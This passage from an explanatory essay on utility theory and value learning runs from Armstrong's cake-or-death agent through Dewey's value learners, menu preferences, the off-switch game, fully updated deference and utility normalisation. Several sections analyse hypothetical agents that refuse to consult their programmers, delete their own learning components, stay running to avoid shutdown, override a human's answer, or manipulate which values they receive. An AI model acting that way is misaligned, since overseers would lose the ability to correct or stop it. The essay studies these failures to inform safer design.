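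James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) goes further than Broome's example. If a person chooses X over Y, then Y over Z, then Z over X, the Y in the first choice and the Y in the second may be different options, because they come at different times and against different alternatives. Dreier concludes that behaviour alone cannot reveal intransitive preferences. He recognises that distinguishing options so finely threatens to make the axioms trivial, so he proposes asking people whether they were drawing the finer distinction. A person who says no can still be inconsistent.

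The designers of an instructed agent can check, without asking it, whether the program that evaluates outcomes takes the instruction as an input. This check provides evidence about how the agent distinguishes outcomes, which its choices alone can't supply. It doesn't make the stored number a utility in the theorem's sense. Dreier thinks it's misleading even to tell people to maximise expected utility, because those who break the axioms have no function to maximise and those who obey them are already maximising one.

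The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen was less interested in saving the axioms. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) he imagines a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the fruit basket but would take one if there were two. Many formal conditions on consistent choice forbid this, because adding a second apple changes the guest's choice between taking the first apple and taking nothing. Sen concludes that one can't judge a set of choices consistent or inconsistent without looking outside it, at the chooser's aims, values or manners. He later distinguished a "culmination outcome", such as having an apple, from a "comprehensive outcome", which includes how the person came to have it.

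Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different comprehensive outcomes, and so are baking a cake on request and baking one against instructions. But if every outcome includes the whole list of options, no outcome appears on two lists, so a condition relating choices across lists never applies.

One can also refuse the finer descriptions and give up the axioms in awkward cases. Maurice's preferences would then be circular but still rational. The instructed agent would likewise have no utility function over cakes and deaths, and its reversal after a new instruction needn't be a fault.

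### Utilities that depend on the state of the world

Economists have another way to write down preferences that change with circumstances. It comes from the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory the probabilities are given. Savage derived them, along with the utilities, from the agent's preferences. He distinguished states of the world, which the agent can't choose, from consequences, which are what happens to the agent. An act f assigns a consequence f(s) to every state s, and the agent ranks acts by

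V(f) = Σ over states s of p(s) × u(f(s)).

Here the utility of a consequence is the same in every state. With state-dependent utility the formula becomes

V(f) = Σ over states s of p(s) × u_s(f(s)),

where each state s has its own function u_s. An umbrella is worth more in the rain than in the sun, and money may be worth more to a healthy person than to a dying one.

The instructed agent fits the second formula exactly. Let the states be the programmer's saying "cake" and the programmer's saying "death", with probabilities p and 1 − p that don't depend on what the agent does. Let u count cakes and v count deaths. The agent then ranks an act by

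p × u(what the act produces after "cake") + (1 − p) × v(what it produces after "death").

This is also the expected value of the combined utility function. Writing the instruction into the outcomes and letting the utility depend on the state are two ways to write the same evaluation of the agent's available acts.

They differ in what else the agent must have preferences about, which Robert Aumann, a mathematician and game theorist, discussed with Savage in an exchange of letters in January 1971. Aumann described a man who loves his wife and believes she has an even chance of surviving an operation she needs. The man can bet either on her survival or on the toss of a fair coin, for the same prize. He may well prefer the first bet, because he'll hardly enjoy the prize if she dies. Under Savage's method, this preference would imply that he thinks her survival more likely than not, which he doesn't.

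Savage acknowledged the difficulty. He answered it by describing consequences so fully that their value no longer depends on the state, and by allowing acts that could never happen. For example, the man might consider an act under which his wife dies on the operating table and is nevertheless restored to him in good health. Savage knew that such language would sound grotesque, but he thought it was useful.

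Savage's approach requires equally odd acts when applied to the instructed agent. One of them yields "cake, after the programmer said 'death'" in a state where the programmer said "cake". The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem avoids this contradiction because its lotteries have no separate states. But it requires the agent to rank a cake after "cake" against a cake after "death", and the agent can't face that choice unless it can affect what the programmer says. Broome described the same problem using Maurice, who can never choose between staying at home instead of going to Rome and staying at home instead of going mountaineering. Maurice's preference and the agent's are each supposed to be consistent with their other preferences, but no choice will show what they are.

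If the observer considers only acts that could really happen, Aumann's difficulty returns. Suppose the agent must act before the programmer speaks. If it gives each instruction a probability of ½, the cake scores 0.5 and the three deaths score 1.5, as before. Another agent might give "cake" a probability of ¼ and value the cake at 2, and give "death" a probability of ¾ and value the three deaths at 2. Its scores would be the same. If its values for other numbers of cakes and deaths change in proportion, the two agents make the same choice among all such acts, so their choices don't reveal which of them expects to hear "death".

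### Does the instruction belong in the outcome?

The programmer's words are a fact in the world, separate from the agent's choice and its options, and a microphone can record them. Dewey's function for an arbitrary agent, by contrast, depends on whether the agent did what it does, which isn't separate from the agent's choice. If the sound of the programmer's words fades and no record survives, however, a later snapshot of the world with a cake in it may be identical whichever word the programmer used. The combined function therefore needs outcomes that include the past, not just snapshots of the world at one moment.

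A comment under *What are we assuming about utility functions?* argues that human values also concern entire histories, since people would prevent past suffering if they could. The commenter looked for a way to restrict utility functions so that not every program would count as a utility maximiser, and found none that worked. Limiting them to states of the world or to low complexity rules out human values. Requiring them to be comprehensible to humans would exclude an AI that had worked out the values of an octopus.

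Complexity is still a useful way to compare utility functions, even if low complexity may be a poor definition of one. Shah describes the theorem as a way to compress a list of choices. Ten possible instructions and three cake outcomes give thirty combined outcomes, which make 435 pairs to choose between and infinitely many lotteries. The combined function determines all of these choices with thirty numbers, so it is much simpler than a list of them. By contrast, for an arbitrary agent that makes twenty yes-or-no choices in a row, a complete rule must specify an action for each of 1,048,575 possible histories, and Dewey's function is no shorter than that rule.

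Requiring the utility function to be simple still doesn't exclude enough. Suppose the agent counted cakes when the number of birds on the windowsill was odd and deaths when it was even. The number of birds is a fact about the world, and the function is just as short as before. The switching agent's function is short too, since it only adds the time of the choice. The bird function seems wrong because the number of birds is no reason to want a cake.

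Broome's rule would exclude this, because it's hard to see how the number of birds could make it rational to prefer one cake to another that is otherwise the same. An instruction can make such a preference rational, at least in ordinary cases. A baker who wants to give people what they asked for can reasonably care whether a customer who receives a lemon cake had ordered lemon, and the instructed agent distinguishes between cakes in the same way. The instruction "death" is a harder case, since most people would deny that being told to kill is a reason to kill. But Broome's rule requires only that it can be rational to prefer three deaths after one instruction to three deaths after the other. Someone might think that killing on orders is worse than killing unprompted, or less bad, and either view is enough to make the outcomes different. An agent that then prefers deaths to a cake has monstrous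 values, which may be irrational on other grounds, but it hasn't violated the axioms.

AlexMennen's agent does less well under the same rule. Someone might care whether a cake came from a gamble because losing a gamble is disappointing, but that wouldn't explain why the agent prefers chocolate when the cake is certain and lemon when there is a coin toss. The switching agent's case depends on whether it has any reason to prefer chocolate on Monday other than that it is Monday and the programmer hasn't yet spoken.

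Armstrong saw that a judgement of this sort is unavoidable. In the post that started the 2014 exchange, he took two universes, A and B, and changed one contingent fact in each to get A′ and B′. An expected utility maximiser that prefers A to B should also prefer A′ to B′, but his unlosing agent might reverse its preference. He answered that this is a problem for the unlosing agent only if the changed fact really is contingent, and that what counts as contingent is "a human definition rather than an abstract true fact" about the universes. If the changed fact is the programmer's instruction, the designers have decided that it isn't contingent in this sense, because they want the agent's preferences to depend on it.

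This supports Armstrong's description of the instructed agent, but it doesn't favour that agent over the others. A designer could equally decide that the day of the week or the list of options matters, and the resulting agent would have a utility function in the same sense. Broome would want a reason for the decision that doesn't depend on what the designer wants. Armstrong's remark suggests he doubted that the universes themselves could provide one.

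Savage and Aumann would have the least trouble with the instructed agent's function, since both discussed functions of that form. Dewey's defender on LessWrong would accept it, as they would any other function. The defender's critic could accept it too, because it can be used to predict what the agent will do. Shah's argument gives no reason to reject it, but implies that we learn little from the mere fact that it exists. Dreier would want evidence that the agent really does distinguish the outcomes, which its program can provide. Broome's answer would depend on whether the programmer's word can be a reason, so he could accept the function for an agent that fills orders and reject it for one that counts birds. Sen could accept the comprehensive outcomes and still deny that consistency over them makes the agent reasonable. People who restrict outcomes to what ends up existing, such as cakes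 and deaths, would reject the function, and so would those who won't redescribe outcomes to save an axiom. For both groups, the agent ranks the same two outcomes differently on different days because of something somebody said.

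## Is an agent with an undetermined utility function equivalent to one with a known function?

Armstrong could have meant several things when he wrote that the instructed agent's utility function isn't determined ahead of time. If the programmer will toss a coin on Tuesday and say "cake" on heads and "death" on tails, then on Monday nothing in the world settles what the agent should value. If the programmer tossed the coin last week and sealed the result in an envelope, the right function is already fixed, but the agent doesn't know it. The function could also be indeterminate, for example if the programmer's answer is so muddled that no investigation could show which function it selects. An agent in that position may have to manage without a single utility function.

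The coin and the envelope are easier cases because the agent can treat what to value as an uncertain fact about the world and give each possible answer a probability. If it uses these probabilities in the right way, it is an expected utility maximiser with a utility function that its designers can set before it starts. If it uses them slightly differently, it would accept a loss to avoid hearing the programmer's answer.

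### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected to building very capable agents by reinforcement learning, because such agents aim to maximise their expected rewards and people want other things. He proposed "value learners" instead, which can learn and maximise a utility function they don't know at the start, as long as their designers tell them what counts as evidence about it. The designers don't need to know the function either. For example, they can build an agent to follow the note in the envelope without having read it themselves.

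The value-loading formula from the Future of Humanity Institute's wiki scores every possible world w and weights each score by p(w | e, a), the probability of that world given the agent's evidence e and action a. A world is a complete history, including the future, so the agent has to predict its own later actions, which depend on how good their results will look to it at the time. Dewey compared this to chess, where the result of a move depends on later moves.

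A commenter under the LessWrong repost noticed that the score depends only on w. We can therefore give it a name of its own:

V(w) = Σ over functions u of u(w) × p(C(u) | w).

As before, C(u) means "u is the correct utility function". The agent maximises the sum of p(w | e, a) × V(w), which is the ordinary expected utility formula with V as the utility function. The commenter calls V "just a complicatedly-written utility function".

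In the cake-or-death example, u1 counts cakes and u2 counts deaths. V must also be defined for worlds in which the agent never asks, and in those worlds each function has a probability of one half of being correct.

| What happens | u1 | u2 | Probability that u1 is correct | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer says "cake", agent makes one cake | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Programmer says "cake", agent causes three deaths | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
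| Programmer says "death", agent makes one cake | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Programmer says "death", agent causes three deaths | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Agent doesn't ask and makes one cake | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0.5 |
| Agent doesn't ask and causes three deaths | 0 | 3 | ½ | 1.5 |

The first four rows are Armstrong's combined utility function. The last two cover worlds in which the programmer never speaks, for which the combined function is undefined.

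The coin and the envelope differ in those last two rows. If the agent never opens the envelope, the note inside still determines which function is correct. Three deaths are worth 3 if the note reads "death" and 0 if it reads "cake". The agent doesn't know which it reads, so it averages the two and gets 1.5. If the programmer never tosses the coin, nothing determines which function is correct, so the designers have to decide how to weight the functions in that world. They could give each function one half, or they could give u1 all the weight whenever the programmer stays silent. An agent built the second way would also maximise expected utility, but with a different V.

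The commenter suggested replacing p(C(u) | w) with p(C(u) | w, e), so that the agent could gain evidence about its utility function. If a world is a complete history, it already contains the evidence, and the change makes no difference. But the commenter pointed out that C(u) might be a matter of logic. For example, the designers might say that the correct function is u1 if some enormous number is prime and u2 if it isn't. The agent could then change its estimate of p(C(u) | w) by doing more arithmetic, without learning anything else about the world. If it put its new estimate into the formula each day, V would keep changing and the agent would be a kind of switching agent. To avoid this, it has to treat the result of its future arithmetic as something else it is uncertain about.

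The same trouble can arise when an agent saves effort by taking a shortcut, such as counting only the utility it expects over the next ten days. On Monday it gives no weight to the eleventh day, but on Tuesday it gives that same day full weight. No single V fits both days, and on Monday the agent has a reason to prevent itself from making sacrifices on Tuesday for the sake of that extra day.

### The agent that would rather not ask

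An earlier formulation of value loading used p(C(u) | e, a) where the later one uses p(C(u) | w). The agent weighted each utility function by the probability that it was correct, given the evidence so far and the action under consideration, and ignored what the resulting world would reveal about which function was correct. *Cake, or death!* describes the problem this causes.

The agent can ask the programmer for free. It expects either answer with a probability of one half, and it knows that it will do what the programmer says. Asking therefore leads to one cake or to three deaths, with equal probability. At the time of the calculation the agent hasn't heard the answer, so the probability that each function is correct, given that it asks, is still one half. It applies these halves in both worlds:

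½ × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) + ½ × (½ × 0 + ½ × 3) = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.

If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 1.5. So it doesn't ask, and would give up as much as 0.5 to avoid hearing the answer.

The corrected rule uses p(C(u) | w). In the world where the programmer says "cake", u1 is certainly correct and the cake is worth 1. In the world where the programmer says "death", u2 is certainly correct and the deaths are worth 3. Asking is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, and not asking is still worth 1.5, so this agent asks and would give up as much as 0.5 utility to do so.

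The first agent is a switching agent whose initial utility function happens to be the average of the two it may switch to, m = ½u1 + ½u2. It goes wrong by judging its future acts by m. Under m, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, whatever the programmer says. Hearing "cake" is therefore bad under m, because it will cause the agent to bake when it could have killed. If the agent could bind itself to kill after either answer, asking would be worth 1.5, and it would no longer mind asking.

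The mistake is easy to make because m is the right function for an agent that will never learn more. If no answer is coming, the expected utility of any act is half its value under u1 plus half its value under u2, which is its value under m. An agent that is unsure whether cakes or deaths matter then makes the same choices as one that is certain that both matter at those weights. If an answer might arrive, the agent that is certain of m has no use for it, but the uncertain agent should follow V, which agrees with m only about acts done without knowing the answer.

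*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) described a more worrying version of the first agent. This system learns its values from training data, and it gives a high rating to worlds full of cheap mechanical dolls that imitate happy people because it has not yet seen an example that would teach it otherwise. It can predict that more data will lower this rating, that it will then build fewer dolls, and that it could prevent this by deleting the part of itself that learns. If it takes the action with the highest current rating, it may delete that part. Soares doubted that designers could rely on protected sections of code to stop a powerful system from doing this, and wanted the system itself to give such actions a low rating.

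In the cake-or-death case, an agent using the corrected rule protects its ability to hear the programmer, since deleting that ability would reduce its expected utility from 2 to 1.5. But it does so only because V already depends on what the programmer says. If designers want to replace V itself with a different function, the agent will judge their plan by its current V.

### Choosing a menu before knowing what you will want

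Economists studied the same situation decades earlier, using menus, which are sets of options. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) considers a person who chooses a menu now and picks one option from it later. The person thinks a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and sometimes thinks two menus combined are strictly better than either alone.

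*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) illustrates this with someone who must choose today the menu for a dinner several months away. If she knew which dish she would want, a menu of fish and steak would be exactly as good to her as a menu of only that dish. So if she strictly prefers the two-dish menu to both single-dish menus, she doesn't yet know what she will want.

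Kreps showed that such a person acts as if she had a list of possible future utility functions. Each item on the list is a "state" s with a function U(b, s) over the options b, and she values a menu x at

V(x) = Σ over states s of [ the highest U(b, s) among the options b in x ].

The conditions for this are mild. She has to rank all menus consistently and never prefer a menu to a larger one that contains it. If adding some dishes to a menu makes no difference to her, adding them to a longer version of that menu must also make no difference.

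The cake-or-death agent fits this pattern. Committing to three deaths is a one-option menu worth 1.5, and committing to a cake is a one-option menu worth 0.5. The open menu, from which the agent will choose after hearing the programmer, is worth 2, strictly more than either commitment, so the agent has a preference for flexibility. The naive agent values the open menu at 1, less than it values being committed to deaths, so it breaks the rule that a larger menu is never worse. Dekel and colleagues dropped that rule for most of their results, partly to allow for people who want to avoid temptation, and the naive agent treats the programmer's answer as a temptation to be avoided.

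A weakness of Kreps's theorem is that different lists of utility functions can explain the same choices. Suppose there are three dishes, and a person always prefers a menu with more of them. She may expect one of three moods, each with a different favourite dish and a tie between the other two. Or she may expect one of three moods in which she ranks all three dishes without ties. Both explanations fit every choice she makes among menus, although they share no moods.

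Dekel and colleagues solved this by putting lotteries on the menus. One of their menus offers dish 1 or a coin toss between dishes 2 and 3. A longer menu adds a coin toss between dishes 1 and 2. With the numbers they chose, both menus have a value of 5 under the first explanation, because the extra coin toss is never better than everything else on the menu. Under the second explanation, the shorter menu has a value of 4.5 and the longer one 5. Her choice between the two menus therefore rules out one of the explanations. More generally, if the list of the person's future preferences is finite and each preference satisfies the expected utility axioms, her choices among menus of lotteries determine the list.

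They also needed an independence axiom for menus. An equal mix of two menus contains a fifty-fifty lottery between each option on the first and each option on the second. By the axiom, if a person prefers one menu to another, she still prefers it after mixing both with the same third menu in the same proportion. Dekel and colleagues proved that if she ranks menus consistently and continuously, isn't indifferent between all of them and satisfies this axiom, she ranks them by a weighted sum of her possible future utilities. If she also never prefers a smaller menu, all the weights are positive.

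This is a direct reply to AlexMennen's objection that an agent which could end up maximising any of several functions isn't an expected utility maximiser. An agent can be unsure which function it will end up with and still have orderly preferences over its present options, as long as those options include menus. The theorem also bears on Armstrong's hope for agents whose values needn't start out as a collection of explicit utility functions. If such an agent's choices among menus satisfy the axioms, it acts as if it had such a collection. Dekel and colleagues took no position on whether a person who satisfies their axioms really foresees her possible future preferences.

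The weights in the sum aren't yet probabilities, because doubling one future utility function and halving its weight leaves every choice among menus the same, much as Aumann's difficulty led us to expect. Ahn and Sarver later showed that an observer who also sees what the person picks from the menu can separate the probabilities from the utilities, if the person correctly anticipates her own choices. For the instructed agent, this would mean watching many runs and counting how often it bakes and how often it kills. If it does each half the time and expects to do so, we can then infer from its choices among menus that three deaths after "death" matter three times as much to it as one cake after "cake".

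### A robot that doesn't know what its owner wants

Kreps's diner can't yet know what she will want, but a household robot's owner may already have preferences that the robot has to discover. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot, often called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the human's reward function, but only the human knows the function at the start.

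Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best joint strategy reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single agent that can't see everything about its situation. The human's reward function becomes one of the hidden facts, like what is behind a closed door. The reward is then one known function of the full situation, which is the same device as writing the instruction into the outcome. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses a similar device from game theory, the Harsanyi transformation, which replaces a player's uncertainty about the rules with a random first move by "Nature" that sets the rules with known probabilities.

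The best-known result about such robots concerns whether they will let people switch them off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot has three options. It can take an action worth U to the human, where the robot is uncertain about U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and let the human decide whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Letting the human decide yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Whatever the value of U, this is at least as good as either acting or switching off, so its expected value is at least as high as that of either. If the robot thinks U might be positive and might be negative, letting the human decide has a strictly higher expected value than both.

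In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind assistance games. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility to Alice is equally likely to be any value from −40 to 60, so booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks, Alice will approve with a probability of 0.6, and the booking will then have an average utility of 30. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from avoiding the booking in the 40% of cases where its utility would have averaged −20.

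When Rob is nearly sure of the answer, it still has a reason to ask, but a much weaker one. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

The cake-or-death agent asks for the same reason. By asking, both agents can pick the best act for each possible utility function instead of one act for all of them. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved the general result that an expected utility maximiser never expects to do worse by learning something for free before choosing. This holds if the agent is certain to update its probabilities correctly and learning doesn't change its options or utility function. The naive agent doesn't contradict Good's result, because it expects to switch to another utility function once it has learned the answer.

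### When the robot has learned enough

Rob defers to Alice because Alice knows something that Rob doesn't. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that this gives people only temporary protection. Once Rob has learned everything it can about Alice's preferences, it learns nothing more from her decisions and has no further reason to defer to them. MIRI called this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a response to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's group at Berkeley.

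The problem can arise before Rob has finished learning. Suppose the cake-or-death agent can let the programmers switch it off. They know whether cakes or deaths are correct and will then do the job themselves, but they achieve only 90% of what the agent could. Being switched off is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the agent, which is better than the 1.5 it gets by acting on a guess. But suppose it can also stay on, watch what the programmers start to do, work out which function is correct and then do the job itself. This option is worth 2, so the agent prefers to keep running, even though it is still completely uncertain about its utility function. This is consistent with the off-switch theorem, because the robot in the theorem can't stay on to watch.

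A defender of assistance games can reply that an agent which has correctly learned what people want will do it, so people lose little if the agent no longer defers to them. A footnote in *The Off-Switch Game* raises the possibility that a robot with exact knowledge of the human's utility function would need no off switch. This reply depends on the true function being among the candidates the agent considers. The 2022 essay has a joke about an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and is uncertain only about the colour. The AI may consult people carefully about the colour, but every function it considers ranks a universe of paperclips highest, so it will not treat anything they say as evidence against paperclips.

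This objection depends on the equivalence between uncertain agents and agents with a known function. The paperclip AI is uncertain about its utility function, but its rule for deriving values from evidence is fixed, so it has a fixed V. It will resist a change to that rule for the same reasons that an agent programmed from the start to make red paperclips would resist a change to its goal. If some of its uncertainty can never be resolved, it will eventually average over the utility functions that remain possible, as the cake-or-death agent does with m when it will get no answer.

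Soares gave a less fanciful example of how the right function can drop out of consideration. Designers might train a system on examples of happy people, which they rate highly, and of pointless suffering, which they rate poorly. The simplest generalisation may be that human-shaped things that announce their happiness are valuable. The designers may not think to include a mechanical doll with a low rating, because the point seems too obvious. Ideally, the system would notice that its data don't settle whether brains matter, and ask. But an agent following V asks only when it thinks the answer might change what it does. If it assigns almost no probability to functions on which brains matter, it sees almost no value in asking.

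### When the human's answer may be wrong

Neth's criticism of the off-switch result applies even to a robot that considers the right functions. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI agents can sensibly be modelled as following decision rules, although nothing in the design of current systems obviously corresponds to such rules. He then argues that the theorem's assumptions about both the robot and the human are too strong.

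The theorem assumes that Alice's answer always matches her preferences. She might misspeak, lie or deceive herself, or Rob might mishear her. Take the second hotel example, in which Rob is 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel, and suppose that there is a probability ε that her answer is the wrong one. If Rob defers, it books a hotel she likes with a probability of 0.9 × (1 − ε), which is worth 45 on average, and a hotel she dislikes with a probability of 0.1 × ε, which is worth −5. The expected utility of deferring is

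0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob stops deferring once ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident Rob will book without asking.

Rob satisfies all of Good's assumptions here, so it never expects to lose by listening to Alice. But deferring to her also requires doing what she says. With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while listening and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would make the booking even if Alice said no. It would think the chance that she likes the hotel and said no by mistake was too high, given how much would be lost by obeying. In terms of menus, the freedom to ignore Alice is an extra option, and an agent with a preference for flexibility never objects to an extra option.

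Neth agrees that Rob is acting rationally by its own lights when it doesn't defer because Alice's answers are unreliable, and that this may look fine to us if Rob's initial probabilities are reasonable. But people proposed uncertain robots because the right utility function is so hard to write down. If Rob's willingness to defer depends on its initial probabilities over Alice's preferences, the designers have to get those right, and Neth sees no reason to think this is easier. He imagines Rob planning a remedy for climate change that turns the sky permanently orange, instead of a hotel booking. A single failure to ask could then be a disaster.

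His other criticism is that some robots might not value information at all. Good's theorem applies to expected utility maximisers, but some people would prefer to build agents that give extra weight to the worst case, or that use ranges of probabilities when they lack the evidence for precise ones. Both kinds of agent sometimes refuse free information. Those that give extra weight to bad outcomes typically violate independence, so the equivalence doesn't apply to them.

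Good's theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will conditionalise, which means that its new probability for any claim will be its old probability for that claim given the evidence. Conditionalising is computationally hard in general, and a realistic agent would know that its updating might go wrong. According to Neth, if an agent gives such failures any nonzero probability, there is some situation in which it maximises expected utility by refusing free information. The cake-or-death agent could be in such a situation. If it thought that hearing "cake" might cause it to conclude wrongly that deaths were correct, asking would be worth less than 2.

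### A prior that actions don't shift

Whatever probabilities the designers write into p(C(u) | w), the agent maximises the expected value of the resulting V. But calling it an agent with a fixed, unknown utility function that it is trying to discover requires something more. It needs a prior over utility functions, meaning the probabilities it starts with, and its own actions must not shift that prior. *Cake, or death!* states this condition as

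Expectation of p(C(u) | a) = p(C(u)), for every action a and every function u,

and calls it conservation of expected correctness. An action may still lead to evidence that moves the probability all the way to 0 or 1. But the average over the evidence that the agent might receive has to equal the probability it started with.

The six-row table meets the condition if the programmer is equally likely to give either answer. Asking makes the probability that u1 is correct either 1 or 0, with an average of ½, and not asking leaves it at ½. If the programmer is 90% likely to say "cake", the average after asking is 0.9, and not asking still leaves it at ½. The condition then fails, although the table and its values for V are unchanged. The agent still maximises expected utility, but its choice of whether to ask now affects how likely each function is to be correct. The sealed note avoids this as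 long as the agent can't tamper with it, because the note makes one function correct whether or not anyone reads it.

An action can shift these probabilities without influencing anything. The commenter who simplified Dewey's formula also noticed that p(w | e, a) treats the agent's action as evidence about the world. Suppose a disease makes people unable to punch themselves in the face. An agent that follows the formula wants to punch itself in the face because being able to do so is a sign of health, although punching doesn't cure the disease. A value learner can make the same mistake about its values. Suppose programmers who want cake tend to build agents that hum, so humming would make the agent 90% sure that u1 was correct. Asking the programmer would then be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. If not humming leaves the odds even, asking is worth 2. The agent therefore doesn't hum, to make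 it more likely that its programmers wanted deaths, even though they wrote their note before they switched it on.

In his 2015 paper, Armstrong reported that designers can fully solve the problem of agents manipulating how they acquire their values if the agents use probability distributions over utility functions. He added that this may be too restrictive, since nobody yet knew of general agents with the features his solution requires.

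## Why would the agent care which instruction it is given?

When the programmer says "cake", the agent learns to follow u1, which counts cakes, instead of u2, which counts deaths. It doesn't learn how large the numbers in u1 should be compared with those in u2. The designers have to choose that when they write the combined utility function, whose general form is

U = I_1·(a1·u1 + b1) + I_2·(a2·u2 + b2).

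As before, I_1 and I_2 indicate which function the instruction selects. The scales a1 and a2 can be any positive numbers, and the constants b1 and b2 can be any numbers. The agent bakes after "cake" and kills after "death" whatever these four numbers are, so nobody can work them out by watching it obey.

Before the instruction is given, the same four numbers determine which instruction the agent would rather hear. Its best result after "cake" is one cake, worth a1 + b1. Its best result after "death" is three deaths, worth 3·a2 + b2. With both scales at 1 and both constants at 0, as in Armstrong's example, "cake" is worth 1 and "death" is worth 3. If the programmer is about to say "cake" and the agent can change that, it will give up as much as 2 units of utility to hear "death" instead. It prefers "death" because the easier job gives it more utility, not because it values death itself, since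 after "cake" it would value three deaths at 0.

Setting a2 to 1/3 makes both instructions worth 1. But if the agent gets a second oven and can make two cakes, "cake" is worth 2 and "death" is still worth 1, so the agent prefers to be told "cake". Adding a constant has the same problem. With both scales at 1 and b1 at 2, each instruction is worth 3, but a second cake raises "cake" to 4.

No other choice of the four numbers would keep the agent neutral between the instructions. Suppose an expected utility maximiser is indifferent between one cake after "cake" and three deaths after "death". Because it prefers two cakes to one, it must prefer two cakes after "cake" to three deaths after "death". To keep the agent neutral, the designers would have to make the numbers depend on what it can do at the time, as methods of compensating an agent for a change of values try to do.

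The scales and the constants don't matter in the same situations. Let p be the probability that the programmer says "cake". The expected utility of an act is then

p·a1·u1 + (1 − p)·a2·u2 + [p·b1 + (1 − p)·b2],

where u1 scores what the act produces after "cake" and u2 scores what it produces after "death". If no act can change p, the part in square brackets is the same for every act and the constants never matter. The scales still matter to an agent that has to do something before the programmer speaks. If an act can change p, the constants matter too, and large ones can outweigh everything else. An agent with b2 set at 1,000 would give up almost any number of cakes to make "death" more likely.

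### Choosing the scales

A person who is unsure which moral theory is right faces a similar problem, since one theory's utilities may be much larger than another's. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong presents work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill on ways to put different utility functions on a common scale. Each method rescales the functions so that some feature of the expected utilities of all the agent's possible policies is the same for every function. Min-max equalises the gap between the best policy and the worst, mean-max equalises the gap between the best policy and the average, and a third method equalises the variance.

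For the cake-or-death agent, these give the following ratios of a1 to a2, if the average counts every option equally:

| Method | One cake or three deaths | One cake, two cakes or three deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 3 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Mean-max | 3 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Variance | 3 to 1 | 1.73 to 1 |

*A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (Armstrong, 2017) explains why the methods agree in the first case. With a2 at 1/3, u1 scores the cake 1 and the deaths 0, and u2 scores the cake 0 and the deaths 1. The two functions use the same scores but swap the options that receive them. We can therefore describe the agent as certain that it wants to score 1 and unsure which option will score 1, which is ordinary uncertainty about the results of an act. With three options, u1 gives the scores 1, 2 and 0, and u2 gives 0, 0 and 3. No rescaling gives the two functions the same set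 of scores, so the argument no longer applies and the methods disagree. If the agent gives each function a probability of one half and will never hear an instruction, it is indifferent between two cakes and three deaths under min-max, but makes two cakes under the other two methods.

Armstrong and his co-workers found no method that was best in every way. They thought min-max was the crudest, but it had the best formal properties. For example, duplicate options don't affect it. If the agent can put either red or white candles on its two cakes, and nobody cares which, the min-max ratio stays at 1.5:1, while the mean-max ratio changes from 2:1 to 3:1. Armstrong still found mean-max the most appealing, because an agent's purpose is to move the result from random to best. A commenter suggested making one dollar worth the same under every theory, but conceded that this could go badly wrong with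 a theory in which dollars don't matter. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for variance, on the grounds that it most plausibly gives every theory an equal say.

These methods determine how much weight to give each utility function while the agent is undecided. They assume that the agent can't change the probabilities, so *Intertheoretic utility comparison* can ignore constants added to the functions. An agent that can influence its programmer needs a different restraint.

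### Refusing to hear a known answer

*Cake, or death!* describes a second problem, which remains after the correction that made the agent willing to ask about its values. Suppose the agent knows the programmer would answer "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, each utility function keeps a probability of one half, so three deaths still have an expected utility of 1.5. The agent therefore kills three people without asking, even though it knows what the answer would be.

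If the agent could make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5. It would then give up as much as 1.5 to have someone confirm what it already knew. Armstrong illustrates the first case with a child who is fairly sure their parents would forbid them to take a cookie, and so takes one without asking.

The agent breaks none of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms here. It consistently ranks three deaths without an answer above one cake after the answer "cake". The fault is in its designers' rule for the probability that each utility function is correct. Under that rule, the probability changes when the agent hears an answer but not when it finds out what the answer would be.

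Probabilities of ordinary facts don't behave like this. Let h be some claim, such as "this oven works", and suppose the agent is about to observe either o or not-o. The average of its possible later probabilities for h is

p(h | o) × p(o) + p(h | not-o) × p(not-o) = p(h and o) + p(h and not-o) = p(h),

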